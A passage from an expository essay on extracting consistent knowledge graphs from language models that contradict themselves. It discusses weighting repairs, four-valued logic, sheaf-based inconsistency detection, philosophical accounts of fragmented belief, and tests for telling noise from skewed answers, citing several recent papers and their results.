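Choosing one repair also hides how close the competing answers were. If the model favors Lyon over Marseille by 51% to 49%, the graph records Lyon as a fact and omits Marseille.

Keeping the weights avoids this, but they should be attached to repairs rather than to individual triples. Suppose the model names each city half the time. A program that gives each triple a weight of 0.5 and treats the triples as independent calculates a 75% chance that Durand was born in France (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) and a 25% chance that he was born in both cities. Giving each repair a weight of 0.5 instead yields 100% for France and zero for both cities.

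Weights also hide how answers vary with wording and depend on which wordings the researcher chooses. These problems matter more for language models than for databases. In the original example, the model nearly always answers Lyon to one wording and Marseille to the other. Averaging over the two wordings gives each city a weight of 50%, the same as for a model that picks between them at random every time. If the researcher adds a third wording that produces Lyon, Lyon's weight rises to 67% even though the model has not changed.

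### Triples with labels

Each triple can be labeled with the prompt that produced it. If the single-valued rule applies only among triples with the same label, Durand's two birthplaces no longer conflict.

A graph that labels each fact with its prompt is close to a log of questions and answers. It records how the model answers each prompt, but it doesn't settle where Durand was born. It also complicates inference. If one prompt produced "Durand was born in Lyon" and another produced "Lyon is in France", someone has to decide whether the two facts can be combined before a program can conclude that Durand was born in France. The number of possible prompts is unlimited, so the labels can cover only a sample of them.

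Allen (2026) argues in *Elenchus* that even a knowledge base built with a human expert should record what the expert defended in discussion. Allen thinks experts don't have a finished formal structure in their heads that can simply be copied out. In the Elenchus system, the expert asserts some statements and denies others, and a language model points out combinations that seem incompatible. The expert then withdraws a statement, refines it or rejects the objection. Each incompatibility the expert accepts goes into the knowledge base and can be traced to the exchange that produced it.

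If that is right about people, it is at least a reason for caution about crawls, which assume that the graph exists before anyone queries the model. But the method is hard to apply when the expert is a model, because a person who withdraws a claim usually remembers doing so, while a model with fixed weights and no added memory retains nothing from one conversation to the next.

### True, false, both or neither

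In the 1970s the logician Nuel Belnap described how a computer could reason with information from conflicting sources. Each statement is marked true, false, both or neither, where "both" means that there is evidence for and against it. This blocks the proof about the Moon at its last step. "Lyon and Marseille are the same place" is now both true and false, so showing that it is false doesn't prove the other half. But ordinary reasoning by elimination is no longer valid either. From "Durand was born in Lyon or Marseille" and "Durand was not born in Lyon", it doesn't follow that Durand was born in Marseille.

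Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, used language models to supply the values. They asked a model whether it could verify a statement and, separately, whether it could refute it. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 400 question-and-answer pairs from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 400 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Half of the answers were correct.

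| Models and questions | True (verified only) | False (refuted only) | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models, GPQA | 21% | 38% | 30% | 11% |
| Smaller models, GPQA | 19% | 31% | 30% | 20% |
| Larger models, SimpleQA | 23% | 36% | 31% | 11% |
| Smaller models, SimpleQA | 23% | 27% | 30% | 20% |

The models both verified and refuted the same statement about 30% of the time. Ignoring every "both" and "neither" result raised the larger models' F1 on SimpleQA from 66 to 74, but left them with a verdict on only 58% of the pairs. This comparison favors the method, because the ordinary true-or-false version had to judge every pair, and almost any sensible way of skipping the hardest 42% would raise the score.

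Allen and colleagues' own results give reason to doubt their view that a "both" verdict means the model's knowledge is contradictory. On SimpleQA, with one style of prompt, the GPT models produced "both" 59% of the time and "neither" about 0.1% of the time, while the Claude models produced "both" 20% of the time and "neither" 30%. A model that tends to do whatever the prompt asks will verify when asked to verify and refute when asked to refute, so it would produce many "both" verdicts and almost no "neither", whatever it had learned about the subject.

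The logic also requires each statement to keep the same value throughout a proof. The program ensures this by taking a majority vote over several samples from the model the first time it evaluates a statement, then storing and reusing the result. The logical guarantees are sound, but the stability comes from storing the result rather than from the model itself.

The approach is more convincing for checking a graph that someone else has written. The team wrote 28 rules and 200 facts about medicines and deliberately made some of the rules false, such as one that benzodiazepines are not addictive. A program derived 712 further statements, and GPT-4o judged each of them. Its disagreements created 92 contradictions, including one for each of the 25 opioids that a false rule had classed as non-addictive. The rest of the knowledge base remained usable. These contradictions are between the false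 rules and the model, so they don't show how well the method handles a model that contradicts itself.

### Answers that fit in pairs but not together

A set of answers can be contradictory even when every smaller group of them is consistent. *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman, 2024) gives the example of the claims that the Earth is flat, that it has a blue sky, and that flat planets have red skies. Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot. The paper compares this to the Penrose triangle, a drawing in which each corner looks possible although no solid triangle could have all three.

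Sheaf theory studies how data on overlapping regions fit together into a whole. Pieces cut from a whole always match where they overlap, but matching pieces may not come from any whole. If matching pieces always come from exactly one whole, mathematicians call the structure a sheaf.

For a language model, the regions could be groups of questions and the data could be its answers. In the birth-order cycle of Ann, Ben and Cara, each answer covers two people, and any two answers share only one person. A single person can't be out of order, so the answers don't conflict where they overlap, but no order of all three people fits every answer. Durand's case is simpler because the two wordings are about the same thing and get conflicting answers.

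Existing algorithms can find a largest part of the data that fits together, and can measure how far the pieces are from agreeing while tolerating small errors. They show where the answers don't fit together, but they don't produce a single graph. Someone also has to choose regions with enough overlaps to reveal the conflicts, but not so many that the calculation becomes impractical.

Huntsman and colleagues have tested only the first step, in which ChatGPT rates how well two claims fit together on a scale from 0 to 10. ChatGPT often gave less than 10 to the pair "flat planets have red skies" and "the Earth is flat". The researchers treat this as a sign that the hidden conflict is detectable, but those two claims are compatible. A more careful model would give all three pairs a 10, and only the next step, which is still a proposal, could reveal the conflict by having a program combine the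 ratings.

### Coherence and fragments

How to interpret conflicting answers depends partly on what it takes to have a belief. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter trying to work out a stranger's beliefs from the stranger's words and behavior has to start by assuming that most of those beliefs are true and that they broadly fit together. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that Davidson considered coherence a precondition of having beliefs at all, so a "belief" that doesn't fit with the others is not really a belief.

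Davidson requires only broad coherence, so a model could be inconsistent about Durand alone and still have beliefs about birthplaces. But if, for most of the people it was asked about, the model named a different city whenever the wording changed, then on this view it would have no beliefs about birthplaces to extract.

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) builds a definition of belief from a related idea by the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, who wrote that "no belief stands in isolation". A model believes a statement in this full sense only if it is confident that the statement is true, believes everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that implies that it is false. Neither of the birthplaces given for Durand meets this definition, but "Lyon is in France" can, so the statements that remain resemble those the strictest repair policy would keep.

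The definition is too strong because nobody believes everything that follows from a belief. Fierro and colleagues also describe a looser standard that counts only relevant consequences. The definition is also too weak, because its test for contradictions compares the statement with only one other belief at a time. The three answers about Ann, Ben and Cara would pass that test because no two of them contradict each other.

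David Lewis gave a different account of contradictory beliefs in the 1980s, using a mistake of his own. He had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs are consistent, but all three together are not, like the claims about the flat Earth. Lewis concluded that his beliefs had been divided into fragments. Each fragment was coherent and guided him in some situations, but he never used all of them at once. Robert Stalnaker used the same idea to explain how someone can believe two things without drawing the obvious conclusion, since the two may belong to different fragments. Andy Egan later argued that fragmentation can be useful to a mind with unreliable sources, because an error in one fragment doesn't spread to the others.

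On this view, a model that answers Lyon in one context and Marseille in another could have beliefs in both contexts. The matching graph would have one label for each fragment instead of one for every prompt. This would improve on the log of questions, provided that the fragments exist and are few. Davidson's demand for coherence still applies within each fragment.

*Epistemology of Language Models* (Kim and Thorne, 2024) illustrates how hard it is to identify fragments. It tested W. V. Quine's idea that beliefs form a web, in which people keep central beliefs, such as general scientific facts, and give up those at the edge. Kim and Thorne showed models 1,709 observations, such as a young amphibian living on land, that each clash with a general fact. When asked for the best explanation, the GPT models kept the general fact about 80% of the time. But when asked which of two statements to revise,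 many models gave up the general fact. Flan-T5-XXL, a small open model, kept it 83% of the time in the first task and 7% in the second.

This could mean that different tasks draw on different fragments or, more mundanely, it could result from the wording of the second task. In that task, the alternative to the general fact was a negative statement, such as that there had been no mistake in the observation. A model that ignored the "no" would have nothing to revise in that statement.

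### Standards for beliefs in models

Herrmann and Levinstein think that a model's behavior is too thin a basis for finding its beliefs, so they look at its activations. They propose four standards for a belief-like representation, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: what researchers read from it is mostly true on subjects where the model ought to be right.
- Coherence: it roughly obeys logic, gives the same result when a sentence is reworded, and also covers combinations of statements.
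- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it when producing text.

Uniformity is the standard most relevant to a single graph, because it requires one procedure for reading every triple. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might instead track the truth piecemeal. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them, which is close to what Lewis described in people. They also treat uniformity as partly practical, since a piecemeal arrangement could satisfy it if researchers learned where to look for each kind of statement.

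A representation can meet one standard without meeting another. For example, the general truth direction that Ying and colleagues found with truth probes may be uniform even if the model doesn't use it.

These standards concern whether a model has beliefs. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) asks whether its beliefs ought to be consistent. It argues that the norms of rationality don't apply to a model trained only to predict text, just as they don't apply to a toaster. The model's task is to match text that is full of contradictions. If half of the sources give Lyon and half give Marseille, a model that reproduces both has done its job. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, so their beliefs should contain none either. The same standard applies to a model once it is tuned to be truthful, and its contradictions then count as failures.

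They extend the argument to degrees of belief, or credences, which they define from the model's probabilities of agreeing and disagreeing after the question "Is it the case that p?":

credence in p = P(agrees) / (P(agrees) + P(disagrees))

If a model says yes with probability 0.54, no with probability 0.06, and something else otherwise, its credence is 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.9. Suppose that its credence is 0.9 for Lyon and 0.8 for Marseille. These can't be probabilities, because Durand was born in at most one of the cities and the two add up to 1.7. Hofweber and colleagues rely on a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which shows that some set of credences that does obey the laws of probability will then be closer to the truth whatever the facts are. The table measures distance with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors:

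| Where Durand was born | Score for 0.9 and 0.8 | Score for 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 0.650 | 0.405 |
| Marseille | 0.850 | 0.605 |
| Somewhere else | 1.450 | 0.505 |

A lower score is better, so anyone who cares only about accuracy should prefer the second pair. The argument gives a reason to want coherent weights in a graph, but it doesn't show that a model has them or that the formula measures one thing. Another wording of the same question could give a different credence, and whoever builds the graph would have to decide which to use.

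Hofweber and colleagues see a difficulty in how tuning connects a model to the truth, since people who rate answers can reward only what they believe is true. A tuned model also retains everything it learned from contradictory text, so when it contradicts itself, it is hard to tell whether it has failed as a truthful assistant or succeeded as a predictor of text. Hofweber and colleagues suggest training models on text with a controlled amount of contradiction, and report that in related experiments the model's probabilities seemed to track that amount.

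When conflicting answers reflect a disagreement among the model's sources, each claim in the graph should be labeled with its source, but the model's answers don't reliably identify their sources. Repairing the conflict would make the graph more consistent but less faithful to what the model learned.

### Noise, skewed answers and fragments

Conflicts that are random point to one noisy store of facts, and conflicts that follow the wording, language or topic point to something else. But there are two possibilities for that something else. The model may keep several bodies of belief for different contexts, or it may have one store and a habit of answering certain questions in a skewed way. The three explanations predict different results:

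| Test | One store, random errors | One store, skewed answers | Several fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same prompt | Answer often changes | Answer mostly stays the same | Answer mostly stays the same |
| Change the context | No more change than repetition causes | Answer changes | Answer changes |
| Ask related questions in each context | Related answers vary at random | Related answers stay the same | Related answers change to match |

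The last test separates fragments from skewed answers. Suppose a model gives Durand's city of birth as Lyon in English and Marseille in Spanish. If it also gives the region of birth as Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes in English and Provence in Spanish, the answers within each language are coherent. If it gives Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes in both, something about the Spanish city question probably skewed the answer. The researcher would have to ask about the region in a new conversation that doesn't mention the city, since the city would give the answer away. Languages suit this test better than ParaRel's templates, because each template is written for one relation and can't be reused for related questions. The test also needs many people besides Durand, since one matching pair could be a coincidence.

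Differences between subjects in how often answers conflict are weaker evidence of fragmented knowledge than they seem. In the study by Allen and colleagues, "both" verdicts made up 64% of the total for video games and 36% for history. That difference isn't random, but a single noisy store of knowledge would also produce it if the models knew less about video games. If the knowledge were split into fragments, the split would show up in the content of the answers.

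Manev's experiment with the Bulgarian perspective comes closer to this because the setting influenced the answer, but the relations it tested allowed several right answers. Liu and colleagues' experiment, which added a subject's English name, points the other way. It suggests that some conflicts between answers in different languages came from trouble reaching a shared store of knowledge.

More samples help a majority vote resolve random errors, provided that the right answer is the most common one. But when the conflicts are between fragments, voting can create contradictions that no single fragment contains. Suppose that a model consistently orders three births as Ann, Ben, Cara in one language, as Ben, Cara, Ann in a second, and as Cara, Ann, Ben in a third. Two of the three languages put Ann before Ben, two put Ben before Cara, and two put Cara before Ann. The majority answers therefore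 form a cycle, even though each language gives a possible order.
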